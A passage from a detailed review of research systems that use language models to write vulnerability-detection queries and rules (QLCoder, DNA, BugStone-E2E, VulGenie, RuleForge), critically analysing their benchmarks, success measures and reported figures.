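The flaws came from CWE-Bench-Java, a collection of Java vulnerabilities with their fixing commits. The researchers could build and use 111 of the 120 older flaws and 65 of the 91 from 2025. They left out flaws that involved configuration files or other languages. QLCoder succeeded on 94 of the remaining 176:

| Type of flaw | What an attacker can do | Flaws | Successful | Rate |
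|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | reach files outside the intended folder | 48 | 31 | 65% |
| Cross-site scripting | put code into pages that other users see | 36 | 18 | 50% |
| Code injection | make the program run supplied code | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Command injection | make the program run system commands | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| Unsafe deserialisation | cause harm through data that the program turns into objects | 6 | 4 | 67% |
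| XML external entities | make the parser fetch files or addresses | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Other types | various | 49 | 19 | 39% |
| **Total** | | **176** | **94** | **53%** |

QLCoder succeeded on 59% of the flaws in the six named types, which mostly fit the pattern of untrusted data reaching a dangerous operation. The last row includes 15 flaws in authentication, authorisation and permissions, and QLCoder solved only 4 of these. A missing permission check often involves no dangerous data to follow, so the query has to detect that the check is absent. A template built around sources and sinks gives little help with that.

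The model may also have read about some of these flaws in training, which could help explain why QLCoder's success rate was 58% for flaws from 2011 to 2024 but 46% for those from 2025. However, the two groups contain different types of flaw, which probably explains much of the drop. By the paper's list, 42 of the 65 flaws from 2025 belong in the "other types" row, compared with 7 of the 111 older ones. All 11 deserialisation and XML flaws date from 2025, and QLCoder succeeded on 7 of them (64%), about the same as its rate for path traversal, where most flaws are older. The comparison is also an imperfect test of memory because some of the 2025 flaws became public before the model's training cut-off in March.

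### The gap between compiling and detecting

Wang and colleagues also tried several coding agents on 20 flaws from 2025, with and without QLCoder. Each agent had up to ten rounds:

| Agent and model | Compiled, without QLCoder | Successful, without | Compiled, with QLCoder | Successful, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 95% | 10% | 100% | 35% |
| Codex, GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 55% | 20% |
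| Codex, GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 24% | 5% |
| Codex, gpt-oss-20b | 25% | 0% | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 0% | 24% | 0% |

Some of the compilation figures, such as 19%, can't be shares of 20 flaws, so they may count individual drafts. Compiling did not guarantee that a query would detect anything. Claude Code wrote valid CodeQL almost every time without help, but succeeded on only two flaws. QLCoder more than doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's compilation rate, but none of the resulting queries succeeded. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may need less help with the syntax.

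The paper's abstract compares QLCoder's 53.4% success rate with 10% for Claude Code alone, but the first figure covers 176 flaws and the second only 20. QLCoder succeeded on seven of the 20 flaws in the table (35%), and Claude Code alone succeeded on two (10%).

A second experiment on 20 flaws removed QLCoder's aids one at a time. It also reports how many queries reached the patched code in the vulnerable version, whether or not they stayed silent after the fix:

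| Setup | Reached the patched code | Successful | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full QLCoder | 16 | 11 | 0.67 |
| No language server | 11 | 5 | 0.32 |
| No documentation or reference material | 11 | 4 | 0.32 |
| No syntax trees | 16 | 5 | 0.41 |
| Claude Code with feedback only | 11 | 2 | 0.33 |

With feedback alone, Claude Code reached the patched code for 11 flaws, but for 9 of those the query also flagged the fixed version. Finding the right part of the program was evidently easier than describing what made it unsafe. The syntax trees seem to help with that description, because removing them left the number of queries that reached the patched code unchanged but cut successes by more than half. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the language server and documentation matter more than the trees is true for reaching the patched code. But removing any one of the three reduced successes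 by six or seven, and a sample of 20 is too small to rank them.

### Comparison with existing queries

The researchers compared QLCoder with CodeQL's own security queries and with IRIS, an earlier system in which a language model identifies a project's sources and sinks but does not write sanitisers or additional flow steps. The comparison covers 130 flaws:

| Measure | CodeQL's own queries | IRIS | QLCoder |
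|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 20.0% | 35.4% | 80.0% |
| Mean precision | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.672 |
| Mean F1 | 0.073 | 0.048 | 0.700 |

Recall and precision have unusual definitions here. Recall is the share of flaws for which a system reports at least one path through the patched code. Precision is the share of its reported paths that pass through that code. Both use only the vulnerable version, so a query can score perfectly and still flag the fixed code. QLCoder's queries for two flaws had 100% precision but failed the success test.

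The definition of precision also lowers the general queries' scores. CodeQL's query for path traversal is meant to find every case in a project. If it finds the catalogued flaw and nine other real ones, its precision here is 10%, because only one of its findings is in the patched code. QLCoder has the patch and aims its query at that code. The large gap in precision is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms an engineer would see from each system.

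The difference in recall is more informative. A query written for one flaw found it four times as often as the general queries did, which suggests that custom queries can cover many flaws that CodeQL's standard set misses. The difference doesn't show that QLCoder would find more unknown flaws, because QLCoder wrote each query from a record of the flaw. IRIS ran out of memory in nine runs, which the researchers counted as misses, but leaving them out would raise its recall to 38% at most.

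### The test that guides the search

The search ends when a query meets the same three conditions that define success. The model receives these conditions at the start, and after each failure it receives feedback on which methods to flag and which to avoid. The final grade uses the same two versions of the project. The 53.4% is therefore the share of flaws for which the model found a passing query within ten attempts at a known test.

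This success rate is the relevant one for an engineer who has a patch and wants a query that separates the two versions, since the engineer can run the same search. It probably overstates how often the model captured the unsafe condition, because a query can also pass by matching an incidental difference between the versions, as Rule A does in the `malloc` example.

Two of the three successful queries in the paper's appendix rely on such differences. One is for CVE-2025-0851, a path traversal flaw in the Java machine-learning library DJL. Unpacking a malicious archive with `..` in its file names could write files outside the intended folder. Most of the query describes this mistake in general terms, but its last lines restrict it to methods named `untar` or `unzip` in classes named `TarUtils` or `ZipUtils`, so it would miss the same mistake in a class with another name. The query also ignores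 any method that calls `validateArchiveEntry`, the check in the fixed version.

The other is for CVE-2025-27528 in Apache InLong, a system for moving data between services. InLong filters dangerous settings out of database addresses, and attackers could bypass the filter by using brackets. The query flags calls to the filter unless its class contains a method named `filterSensitiveKeyByBracket`, which exists only in the fixed version. It therefore checks for the fix rather than the vulnerability, a problem Wu and colleagues warned about. The query would flag safe code if a developer renamed the new method. It would also miss the vulnerability if a later change broke the method but kept its name, which is a serious weakness for regression testing, one of the uses the paper proposes.

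Three published examples can't show how many of the 94 successful queries have this problem. The paper also doesn't report how many first drafts would have passed, so the contribution of the feedback is unknown. But Claude Code with the same feedback and without the other tools succeeded on only 2 of 20 flaws, so repeated attempts alone are not enough.

The stopping rule also affects the figures for time. An average search, including failures, took 62 minutes and cost $2.90. A search ends early when it succeeds, while failures use all ten rounds, so most quick searches are successes. Wang and colleagues note that about 97% of searches that finished within 3,000 seconds succeeded, and they suggest stopping at that point. By the paper's list of times, about 62 searches finished within that limit, about 60 of them successfully, so stopping there would have lost roughly 34 of the 94 successes.

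### Searching other projects, and DNA

Running the queries on other projects would show whether they can find variants. Wang and colleagues give one example, a query that led them to report two previously unknown bugs in two other repositories. They don't identify the query or say whether the developers confirmed the bugs, and they don't report a systematic test of the other queries. Such a test would be practical, because CodeQL's editor extension can already run a query on 1,000 popular public repositories.

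*DNA* (2026) mainly aims to find variants. Like QLCoder, it gives a model the CVE information and the patch and asks for a CodeQL query. It focuses on repairing names that the model invents, and does this in two stages. First, an ordinary program corrects common, predictable mistakes. The model then fixes the remaining errors using compiler and language server messages and passages from the matching CodeQL documentation.

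The researchers tested DNA on 11 flaws in open-source projects, including the media player VLC, the video software FFmpeg, the XML parser Expat and the web library React. In 54 runs without human help, 44.4% of the queries compiled, compared with 12.0% when the model received a simple prompt and no repairs. This is far below QLCoder's 100%, but several of DNA's test projects are in C or C++, and the researchers found code with many macros particularly difficult. Macros are abbreviations that the compiler expands before it processes the code, so the code CodeQL analyses can look quite different from the lines in a patch.

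The compilation rate does not measure how many of DNA's queries distinguish vulnerable code from fixed code. Queries that compile list suspicious places in the code, which a person must check.

The most detailed example is CVE-2025-55182, known as React2Shell, which allowed attackers to run code without logging in on servers that use React Server Components. DNA used the public patch and advisory to produce a working query that narrowed the search to a small set of code paths. One of them was a previously unknown candidate, which the researchers reported to the project and say proved technically valid.

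## BugStone-E2E: search rules from past vulnerability fixes

BugStone-E2E, which Wu and colleagues at IBM Research presented in 2026, derives search rules from thousands of past fixes by combining those that repair the same kind of mistake. KNighter, QLCoder and DNA each start from a single flaw and its patch. A language model still has to inspect each call that BugStone-E2E's rules point to, so the rules are not finished detectors like a checker or a CodeQL query.

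### The first BugStone

*One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version built for the Linux kernel. This version turns a patch into a one-sentence rule and lists every call in the kernel to the relevant function. A model then checks the code around each call for violations of the rule.

One 2016 patch added a missing check after `create_singlethread_workqueue`, which sets up a queue for background work and returns `NULL` if it fails. The resulting rule requires code to check the returned value before using it. BugStone found 197 pieces of code that called the function, and the model flagged 10 of them. The researchers confirmed four violations, three of which were bugs like the original.

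To measure how well models apply such rules, the researchers collected 1,910 kernel patches written by the teams behind 23 security studies. They excluded 1,021 that were beyond BugStone's scope, such as fixes for flaws involving parallel tasks or complicated interactions between functions. They sorted 850 of the rest into 80 recurring patterns. One patch per pattern supplied the rule, and the other 770 each supplied a function before and after its fix. To pass a test, a model had to judge both versions correctly, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

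| Model | Code only | Code and example patch | Code and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 8B | 16.8% | 39.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.0% | 50.9% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0% | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 4 | 17.3% | 63.9% | 79.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.1% | 71.9% | 80.8% |
| o4-mini | 37.3% | 77.8% | 83.1% |

Every model did better with the rule than with the patch, and the shorter rule cut the input from about 2,250 tokens to 870. With BugStone's rules, the pass rate ranged from 52.5% to 83.1% depending on the model.

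The researchers scanned the whole kernel with 135 rules. They derived 119 by reading the 1,910 patches themselves. For the other 16, they had a small model summarise more than a million kernel patches, then reviewed the largest groups of similar summaries. Most of the rules are simple, and 111 of them require code either to check the result of a function that can fail or to release something when a later step fails.

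Llama 4 examined 148,664 pieces of code and flagged 22,568. The researchers checked a random sample of 400 flagged cases and confirmed 246 (61.5%) as real violations, so the share among all flagged cases should be within about five percentage points of that. Llama 4's precision was much higher, at 92.2%, on the 770 pairs, where half of the functions were faulty. Most calls in the kernel are probably fine, which gives the model many more chances to raise a false alarm.

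A rule violation is also not necessarily a vulnerability. The 246 cases include 85 type errors, 80 leaks of memory or other resources, 22 invalid pointer accesses and 59 miscellaneous problems such as slow code. Some violations are harmless because certain startup functions leave out error handling on purpose. Wu and colleagues overstated the result when they later cited the 246 cases as "true vulnerabilities".

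### From 19,325 records to 1,033 rules

BugStone-E2E automates the collection of rules and extends it to twelve programming languages. It begins with severe flaws published between 2022 and 2026:

| Stage | What remains | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flaws | 19,325 CVE records | |
| Open-source software | 5,902 records | records with no identifiable open-source project on GitHub |
| Verified fixes | 2,710 commits | records that the system could not confidently link to a fix |
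| Validated cases | 2,662 cases | fixes with mostly unrelated edits, no clear dangerous operation or a cause specific to one project |
| First rules | 1,757 rules for 266 types of weakness | |
| Final rules | 1,033 rules for 56 families of weakness | overlapping rules, which the system merges |
| Packages | 172 | |

The search for fixing commits caused the largest loss of records among the open-source flaws. Of the 5,902 records, 2,439 linked directly to a commit, and the system verified 1,944 fixes from these links. For records without a usable link, a model-driven agent searched the project's history around the time of the report and compared likely commits with the description of the flaw. This added 766 fixes, 28% of all verified fixes. The system verified no fix for the other 3,192 records, because the agent found either no convincing commit or too many plausible ones to check.

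By contrast, the system rejected only 48 of the 2,710 verified fixes as unsuitable for a rule. This 98% acceptance rate is not comparable with the success rates of KNighter and QLCoder, because their tools had to pass a test on real code. BugStone-E2E only had to judge that a fix contained usable evidence, and Wu and colleagues do not describe running each rule on the code it came from.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of weakness types, often has several entries for one detection problem. Separate rules for each entry would lead the scanner to the same calls repeatedly, so the system groups related entries into families and merges the overlapping rules within each family. Each package contains all the rules for one family in one language, instructions for the inspecting model, and a script that filters out harmless calls.

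The rules vary widely in how far they generalise. The best-supported patterns are based on many independent fixes, such as 27 CVEs for PHP programs that print untrusted text into web pages with `echo`. But the system derived 1,757 first rules from 2,662 cases, an average of about 1.5 cases per rule, so many first rules must have come from a single fix unless the system often counted one case towards several rules. Merging raises the average to about 2.6 cases per final rule.

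### The Python command-injection rule

One of the better-supported rules comes from the thirteen Python CVEs in which outside data reached a shell, the program that interprets typed system commands. In one, the text-recognition software PaddleOCR derived a folder name from a path the user picked in a file dialog and inserted that name into a command. A name containing shell syntax could therefore change what the command did.

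The rule has these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Search anchors | calls that run a shell command, such as `os.system` |
| Faulty pattern | data from outside the program reaches the call without sufficient quoting or cleaning |
| Fixed pattern | quoting or cleaning makes the data safe before it reaches the call |
| Instructions for verification | find out whether an attacker can control the data, follow it through the calling functions and look for guards or sanitisers on the way; return a verdict with the call, the data's route and the protections as evidence |
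| Origin | the thirteen CVEs |

An invented example shows the difference between the two patterns. The first line is faulty. In the second, `shlex.quote` makes the shell treat the whole path as plain text:

```python
os.system("convert " + path + " out.png")
os.system("convert " + shlex.quote(path) + " out.png")
```

A patch that replaces the first line with the second adds only `shlex.quote`. If a model used the added code as its search anchor, the rule would find programs that already quote their data and miss every unprotected `os.system` call. This mistake is more likely when a patch puts its check in another function or file, because the dangerous call may then not appear among the changed lines.

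BugStone-E2E guards against this by requiring every search anchor to be an operation that was in the code before the fix, not a sanitiser, guard or replacement function that the patch introduced. This should prevent the search from starting in the wrong place, but it doesn't test the rest of the rule. The description of the fixed pattern could still be tied to one patch, like QLCoder's query for Apache InLong, although a model inspecting the code might recognise a safe alternative that a predefined query would miss.

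### From a call to a finding

Wu and colleagues scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with the same settings. The scans show how many calls each stage removes.

The scanner first parses the source code, without building the program, and lists every call that matches a search anchor. In Pillow, it found 30,594 matches. Ordinary scripts then discarded 21,584 calls that were clearly harmless, and removing duplicates left 8,115 candidates for the inspecting model. This stage uses no model, so every scan produced the same list.

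An agent can improve the filtering scripts as the scan proceeds. The model inspects a sample of calls, and the agent looks for simple features shared by those the model judged harmless. It adds a feature to the filter only if this would not remove any sampled call that the model considered faulty or uncertain. In a test on ten packages that matched very many calls, this procedure produced new filters for seven and removed 261 of the 814 sampled calls judged harmless. The filters kept all 165 faulty or uncertain calls, but the procedure guarantees this, so the test does not show whether they would remove real flaws outside the samples. Across 15 programs, filtering reduced the candidates from about 745,000 to 293,000.

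The inspecting model, usually OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, receives a few candidates at a time, all from the same file and all matching the same rule. It can read nearby code, trace data through other functions and look for protections. On Pillow, it judged an average of 134 locations faulty, fewer than 2% of the candidates.

The last step is a runtime test, which the researchers did not carry out for Pillow. An agent builds the program in an isolated environment and tries to make it reach the reported call under the conditions in the finding. The agent then looks for a sign of the flaw, such as a crash, a memory-error report or a harmless signal that shows an outsider could control the operation. BugStone-E2E restores the environment after each test so that one test can't affect the next.

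### What the runtime tests established

In scans of 14 programs, the inspecting model reported 2,933 distinct findings, and 644 of them (22%) gained runtime evidence. There are two stricter grades. A finding reaches the first if the agent produces a working demonstration of the attack. The second, which fewer findings reach, is "confirmed exploitable". Wu and colleagues do not explain exactly what a demonstration must show to qualify for it.

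| | FreeBSD | PyTorch | Twelve other programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings from model inspection | 2,189 | 295 | 449 | 2,933 |
| Examined in the runtime stage | 1,485 | 195 | 445 | 2,125 |
| Runtime evidence | 459 | 95 | 90 | 644 |
| Working demonstration | 40 | 95 | 89 | 224 |
| Confirmed exploitable | 16 | 27 | 19 | 62 |

The 22% understates the success rate of the tests, because 808 findings never reached the runtime stage. Wu and colleagues describe these as a backlog, mostly from the operating system FreeBSD, not as failures. The system found runtime evidence for 30% of the 2,125 findings it examined and rejected 1,099 (52%) as harmless or not exploitable. For the other 382, it had an argument from the source code that an attacker could reach the flaw, but no runtime evidence. The totals have no separate entry for programs that the agent could not build or run, so any such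 cases are presumably among the 382.

The runtime stage rejected more than half of the findings it examined, even though the inspecting model had given code evidence for each one, which suggests that findings based on inspection alone are unreliable. Some of the rejections may also be wrong, since a model reviews the findings again at the start of the runtime stage and an agent designs the tests.

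Only 40 of the 459 FreeBSD findings with runtime evidence also had a working demonstration, compared with 184 of 185 in the other programs. Those 459 findings make up 71% of the headline figure. A crash shows that an operation can fail under test conditions, but an attacker may be unable to create those conditions on a real system. The 62 confirmed cases, which are 2% of all findings, are the strongest evidence.

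Four programs had findings but no runtime evidence: WordPress, the Java library Guava, OpenSSH and OpenAI's Python client. The entry for OpenAI's client is puzzling, because Wu and colleagues also tested automatic repair on 11 findings from that program, each with a reproducible demonstration. Those 11 findings may come from a separate scan. The repair experiment covered 23 findings in all. The agent that wrote the patches reported that every patch blocked the demonstrated attack, but the researchers did not rerun the tests.

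KNighter reports how many of its findings developers confirmed, but Wu and colleagues do not, so only the system's own tests support the 644 findings.

### How much depends on the inspecting model

The ten scans of Pillow, which used the same rules, candidates and model, each reported between 125 and 147 locations. Together they reported 243 distinct locations, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. Almost all of the variation came from the model judging the same code faulty in one scan and harmless in another. Its verdicts on calls inspected in the same batch tended to change together, which is a reason to keep batches small.

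Wu and colleagues also gave the same 8,115 candidates to six other models, once each:

| Inspecting model | Findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (average of ten scans) | 134 | $161 |
| GPT-5.5 | 127 | $900 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 125 | $71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 121 | $869 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | $575 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 31 | no usage charge |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | $330 |

With the same rules, the number of findings ranged from 8 to 134, so the count alone doesn't show how good the rules are. It can't be used to rank the models either, because nobody checked which findings were real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have missed many flaws or avoided many false alarms.

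The researchers conclude that several scans with a small model give better coverage than one scan with an expensive model. Ten GPT-5 mini scans together reported 97 to 99% of the findings from each of the three larger or newer OpenAI models. Five GPT-5 mini scans cost about as much as one GPT-5.5 scan and recover 86% of the 243 locations on average. But these percentages measure coverage of reported findings, and the extra findings could mostly be false alarms.

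The 21 vulnerabilities that Pillow's developers fixed after the tested version give a better indication. A typical scan found one of them, and ten scans together found four. Only five reached the model as candidates. The filter had removed two, and the search had never listed the other 14, eight of them because BugStone-E2E had no rules for their type of weakness. Most of the misses on Pillow came from the rules and the search, so a stronger inspecting model could not have recovered them.

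### A comparison on wolfSSL

BugStone-E2E did much better on wolfSSL, an encryption library written in C. The researchers again used an old version and collected 64 flaws that later releases fixed. They counted a flaw as found if a system reported a problem in the same function. With GPT-5 mini, BugStone-E2E found 33 (52%). OpenAI's Codex security scanner found 22 with GPT-5.5. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's open-source scanner found 15 and Visa's found 3.

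This is good evidence that rules can help a small model compete with larger ones that search more freely. However, two features of the test may have favoured BugStone-E2E. First, it reported the most findings, 103 with one model and 70 with another, compared with 52 from Codex, and each extra report could name the right function for the wrong reason. Second, the flaws date from the same period as the CVEs used to make the rules. Wu and colleagues do not say whether they removed rules that came from wolfSSL's own later fixes. If they did not, BugStone-E2E may have searched for some flaws using rules made from the patches that fixed them.

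The other systems found eight flaws that BugStone-E2E missed with both of its models, and no system found another 21. One of those was the reuse of a number that must be different for each encrypted message. The mistake lies in the relation between one encryption and the next, and no single call is wrong, so a rule has no faulty call to search for. Wu and colleagues accept this as a limit of the design, along with configuration errors and one-off design flaws.

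### VulGenie's rules for Java interfaces

In *Patch-Guided Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Liao and colleagues derive a general rule by finding the dangerous operation behind a single patch, rather than by merging many patches. Their system, VulGenie, uses a language model to help write rules for Java interfaces, the functions that a library offers to other programs. Static analysis then looks for violations.

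Chen and colleagues found that only 23.2% of the functions that needed protection appeared directly in the lines changed by a patch. VulGenie therefore groups related edits and separates the new defence from the rest of the patch. It then follows the unsafe data through the unpatched code to find the function that the defence protects.

CVE-2024-36404, a flaw in the mapping library GeoTools, shows why this is necessary. GeoTools passed users' expressions to another library, JXPath, which could run functions named in them. The patch changed 263 lines, but only 15 added security restrictions on the route from the user's data to the dangerous functions. The main defence was a single line that gave JXPath an empty list of permitted functions.

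From this patch, VulGenie produced a rule for JXPath's `selectNodes` with three parts:

- The function's full name and the type of its argument identify the call.
- The call is exploitable if an attacker controls the expression and nothing restricts which functions it can run.
- The reference defence is to call `setFunctions` with an empty function library first.

VulGenie also identified the same weakness in `selectSingleNode`, which the patch did not mention. Rules for the two functions uncovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities in Convertigo, a different application.

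Chen and colleagues ran VulGenie on 150 recent Java patches. Security experts judged 198 of the resulting rules correct, a precision of 81.8%, and CodeQL's existing knowledge did not cover 177 of them. VulGenie found 46 developer-confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities in current versions of ten popular Java applications. Developers have fixed 26, and ten have CVE numbers. CodeQL found 18 vulnerabilities in the same applications.

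VulGenie's total of 46 is much smaller than BugStone-E2E's 644, but it has stronger outside support because the developers of the affected applications confirmed the flaws. VulGenie's experts also graded its rules before any search. BugStone-E2E has no comparable figure for its 1,033 rules, so it is harder to tell whether a poor result comes from a bad rule or a bad inspection.

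## RuleForge: web-attack rules from vulnerability descriptions

RuleForge, which Garg and colleagues describe, writes rules that recognise attacks in web requests, whereas the systems in the last three sections search source code for flaws. RuleForge works from a Nuclei template rather than the patch. The template is a short file that describes a flaw and includes an example of the attack.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) compares logged requests with these rules and labels each match with the CVE number of the flaw that the sender apparently tried to exploit. In 2025, the NVD published more than 15 times as many high-severity flaws as an internal team could cover by hand. In the manual process described in Amazon Science's *How Amazon uses agentic AI for vulnerability detection at global scale*, an analyst found public code demonstrating the attack, studied it, wrote a rule, ran it on traffic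 logs and adjusted it to reduce false alarms. A second engineer then reviewed the result. RuleForge automates every step before that review.

### What a Nuclei template contains

The simplest template in *Basic HTTP Examples*, by Nuclei's developer ProjectDiscovery, requests a site's home page and checks the reply for one piece of text. The part that checks the reply is called a matcher. In a template for a real flaw, the request has to trigger the flaw, and the matcher checks for a sign that it did.

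RuleForge relies on the template's description of the flaw and its example requests. The template's matchers are less useful because they describe the server's reply, while RuleForge's rules inspect the request.

Only a small fraction of known flaws have a template, and the production version of RuleForge can't write rules for the rest.

Each week, RuleForge downloads the templates and ranks the flaws that have no rule yet. Flaws rank higher if they appear in the US catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities or in security news. Flaws in business software also rank higher if they let an outsider run commands or bypass the login. Isolated flaws in plug-ins rank lower.

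### The path-traversal rule

Garg and colleagues' example is nevertheless a flaw in a plug-in, a navigation tool for Jira, which is a program for tracking work. According to the official CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-26256* (2023), versions before 2.0.52 let anyone read files on the server without logging in, by changing the `fileName` value in a request to one of the plug-in's addresses. This is path traversal, the same type of flaw as in the download example in the QLCoder section.

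RuleForge's rule has two conditions, and a request must meet both:

- The address on the server is exactly `/plugins/servlet/snjFooterNavigationConfig`.
- The query string, the part of a web address after the question mark, contains `../../`.

If the rule checked only the first condition, it would flag ordinary visitors whose browsers load the plug-in's settings. Checking only the second would flag path traversal attempts against other products and label them with the wrong CVE number. A harmless request is unlikely to meet both conditions, since a visitor has no reason to send `../../` to this address.

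The rule is also narrow, because its exact comparison would fail for organisations that install Jira under a longer address, such as one that begins with `/jira`.

### Five candidates and five checks

For each flaw, a language model writes five candidate rules in parallel. RuleForge picks a random temperature between 0.7 and 0.9 for each one. Temperature controls how much a model's output varies, so the candidates are likely to differ. When a candidate fails a check, the model receives feedback and tries again, up to five times per candidate, or 25 times per flaw. Garg and colleagues say five candidates consistently give better results than one, but don't report figures for this.

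A rule has to pass these checks:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Synthetic requests | classifies at least 8 of 10 invented requests correctly |
| Model judge | scores at least 0.5 for sensitivity and 0.7 for specificity |
| Production traffic | matches requests from 10 to 500 internet addresses |
| Address reputation | more than 70% of those addresses have a malicious label |
| Human review | a security engineer accepts the rule |

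**Synthetic requests.** A model writes seven malicious requests and three harmless ones, based on the examples in the template. RuleForge allows two errors because the model sometimes labels its own requests wrongly. A rule that flags all seven attacks can therefore pass even if it also flags two of the three harmless requests. This makes the test weak on precision, which AWS considers the priority, and repeated attempts make it easier for a poor rule to pass.

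The harmless requests are also the hardest part of the test to write well. A template shows what an attack looks like, but it contains no legitimate requests that resemble the attack, and those are the requests most likely to expose an overly broad rule.

RuleForge uses Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge. The model reads the rule and the description of the flaw, then estimates the probability that the rule misses some of the attacks described and the probability that it targets something that merely tends to accompany the attack. RuleForge subtracts these estimates from 1 to get the sensitivity and specificity scores, respectively. For example, if the judge estimates a 20% chance of missed attacks and a 10% chance of a wrong target, sensitivity is 0.8 and specificity is 0.9. Both scores are based on the model's estimates, although the terms usually refer to measured rates.

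If either score is too low, RuleForge adds the judge's reasons to the next prompt. This feedback is more helpful than the synthetic test result, which doesn't show which part of the rule is wrong.

RuleForge runs the rule over a random sample of up to five billion production traffic records a month. A rule that matches more than 500 addresses is probably too broad. One that matches fewer than 10 may be wrong, or it may be correct but target a flaw that few attackers have tried yet. The check can't distinguish these two cases, which is a drawback for a system meant to provide rules soon after a flaw becomes public.

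This check and the next one apply only to rules that ignore the request body, the part that carries data such as a submitted form. Garg and colleagues consider these rules the most likely to raise false alarms. Rules that inspect the body appear to go straight from the judge to human review.

RuleForge looks up the reputation of the matching addresses in several sources, including MadPot, Amazon's network of decoy servers that record what attackers do. If a rule matches 100 addresses, at least 71 must have a malicious label. The rest could belong to ordinary users or unidentified attackers.

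An address's reputation describes the sender, not the request. Attackers often try many flaws in turn, so a rule that matched the wrong attack could pass easily and then label those requests with the wrong CVE number. Garg and colleagues call the sample production web traffic, but Amazon Science mentions logs from MadPot's decoy servers as an example. Decoy servers have few legitimate visitors, so if they supply much of the sample, even a broad rule would mostly match attackers.

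**Human review.** A security engineer checks whether the rule is correct, effective and unlikely to raise false alarms. The model then revises the rule using the engineer's comments. Garg and colleagues don't report how many rules the engineers reject, which would be the most direct measure of the quality of RuleForge's output.

### Self-ratings and the judge's scores

A simpler design would ask the model to rate each rule as it writes it. Garg and colleagues tried this and found that the ratings were always between 0.7 and 0.9, whether the rule was good or bad, so a minimum rating of 0.7 would have accepted every rule.

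Using a separate judge and a different kind of question worked better. The judge scored rules more accurately when asked about their faults than when asked whether they were correct. Specific questions, based on what human reviewers look for, also worked better than general ones. Amazon Science attributes the improvement mainly to separating writing from judging. But the separate judge also did badly with general questions, so the wording must account for at least part of the improvement.

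The researchers tested the judge on 100 rules, using the product of its two scores as an overall confidence score. They report two measures:

- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen good rule scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The judge's AUROC was 0.75.
- Expected calibration error measures how far the scores are from the actual success rates. The judge's error was 0.17, where 0 is perfect.

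To calculate the calibration error, researchers sort the rules into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of its rules that are good:

calibration error = Σ (*n*<sub>g</sub> / *N*) × |share good<sub>g</sub> − average score<sub>g</sub>|

Here *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of rules in group *g* and *N* is the total. Suppose that 60 rules have an average score of 0.8 and 36 of them (0.6) are good, so the gap is 0.2. The other 40 have an average score of 0.3 and 16 of them (0.4) are good, so the gap is 0.1. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16, close to the judge's actual result. With an error this large, a score of 0.8 shouldn't be read as an 80% chance that the rule is good.

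An AUROC of 0.75 means the judge ranks a bad rule above a good one about a quarter of the time. With 100 rules, split fairly evenly between good and bad, chance alone could move the AUROC by about 0.1 in either direction.

More importantly, the researchers used the address check, not engineers' judgment, to decide which of the 100 rules were good, so the AUROC measures how well the judge predicts the result of that check, including when the check is wrong. This is still useful to Amazon, because looking up addresses takes a lot of resources and the judge can discard many rules first. When the researchers raised the minimum confidence score, far fewer rules failed the address check, while most of the rules that passed it remained.

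The judge is also from the same model family as the rule writer. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore favour the writer's rules, and suggest using a different family.

Garg and colleagues compared the judge's written reasons with those of human experts for nine rules. In one case, an expert found a pattern for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a request, too loose, and the judge also noticed that it would match any value with a single quotation mark. The reasons agreed for six of the nine rules. For the other three, the judge overlooked problems that the experts had found. Garg and colleagues warn that six out of nine could easily be chance (*p* = 0.25, if agreement and disagreement were equally likely). Amazon Science repeats the figure without this warning.

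### The comparison on 50 flaws

To measure the judge's effect on finished rules, the researchers ran RuleForge twice on the same 50 CVEs, with up to five retries per rule. In one run, a rule only had to pass the synthetic test, and the model's only feedback was how many of the ten requests the rule had classified correctly. In the other, the judge also scored each rule and explained any low scores.

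The two runs produced the same number of true positives, but the run with the judge had 67% fewer false positives and 71% fewer rules that matched no addresses. These figures count whole rules, so a false positive is a bad rule that got through, not a single false alarm. The judge evidently removed or improved many bad rules without reducing the number of good ones.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of bad rules, which Garg and colleagues don't give. A 67% reduction could be a fall from 3 to 1 or from 30 to 10. The comparison also combines two changes, because the judge both rejected rules and explained how to improve them. A run with the scores alone would have shown how much the explanations contributed.

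The 71% reduction is harder to interpret because a rule with no matches could be a good rule for a flaw that nobody tried to exploit in the sampled traffic.

Garg and colleagues describe the 67% reduction as a production result in their abstract, and write in their conclusion that RuleForge has achieved it "since production deployment" on 1 August 2025. But in their detailed account, they attribute both percentages to the experiment on 50 CVEs. They don't report a separate measurement of false positives after deployment.

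### What the 336% figure measures

Garg and colleagues report that RuleForge had a "336% productivity advantage" over human rule writers in the last four months of 2025. The figure compares the number of rules produced, so read literally, it means RuleForge produced about 4.4 rules for each one people wrote. RuleForge's output had risen 419% from an earlier baseline, while human output had risen 38%.

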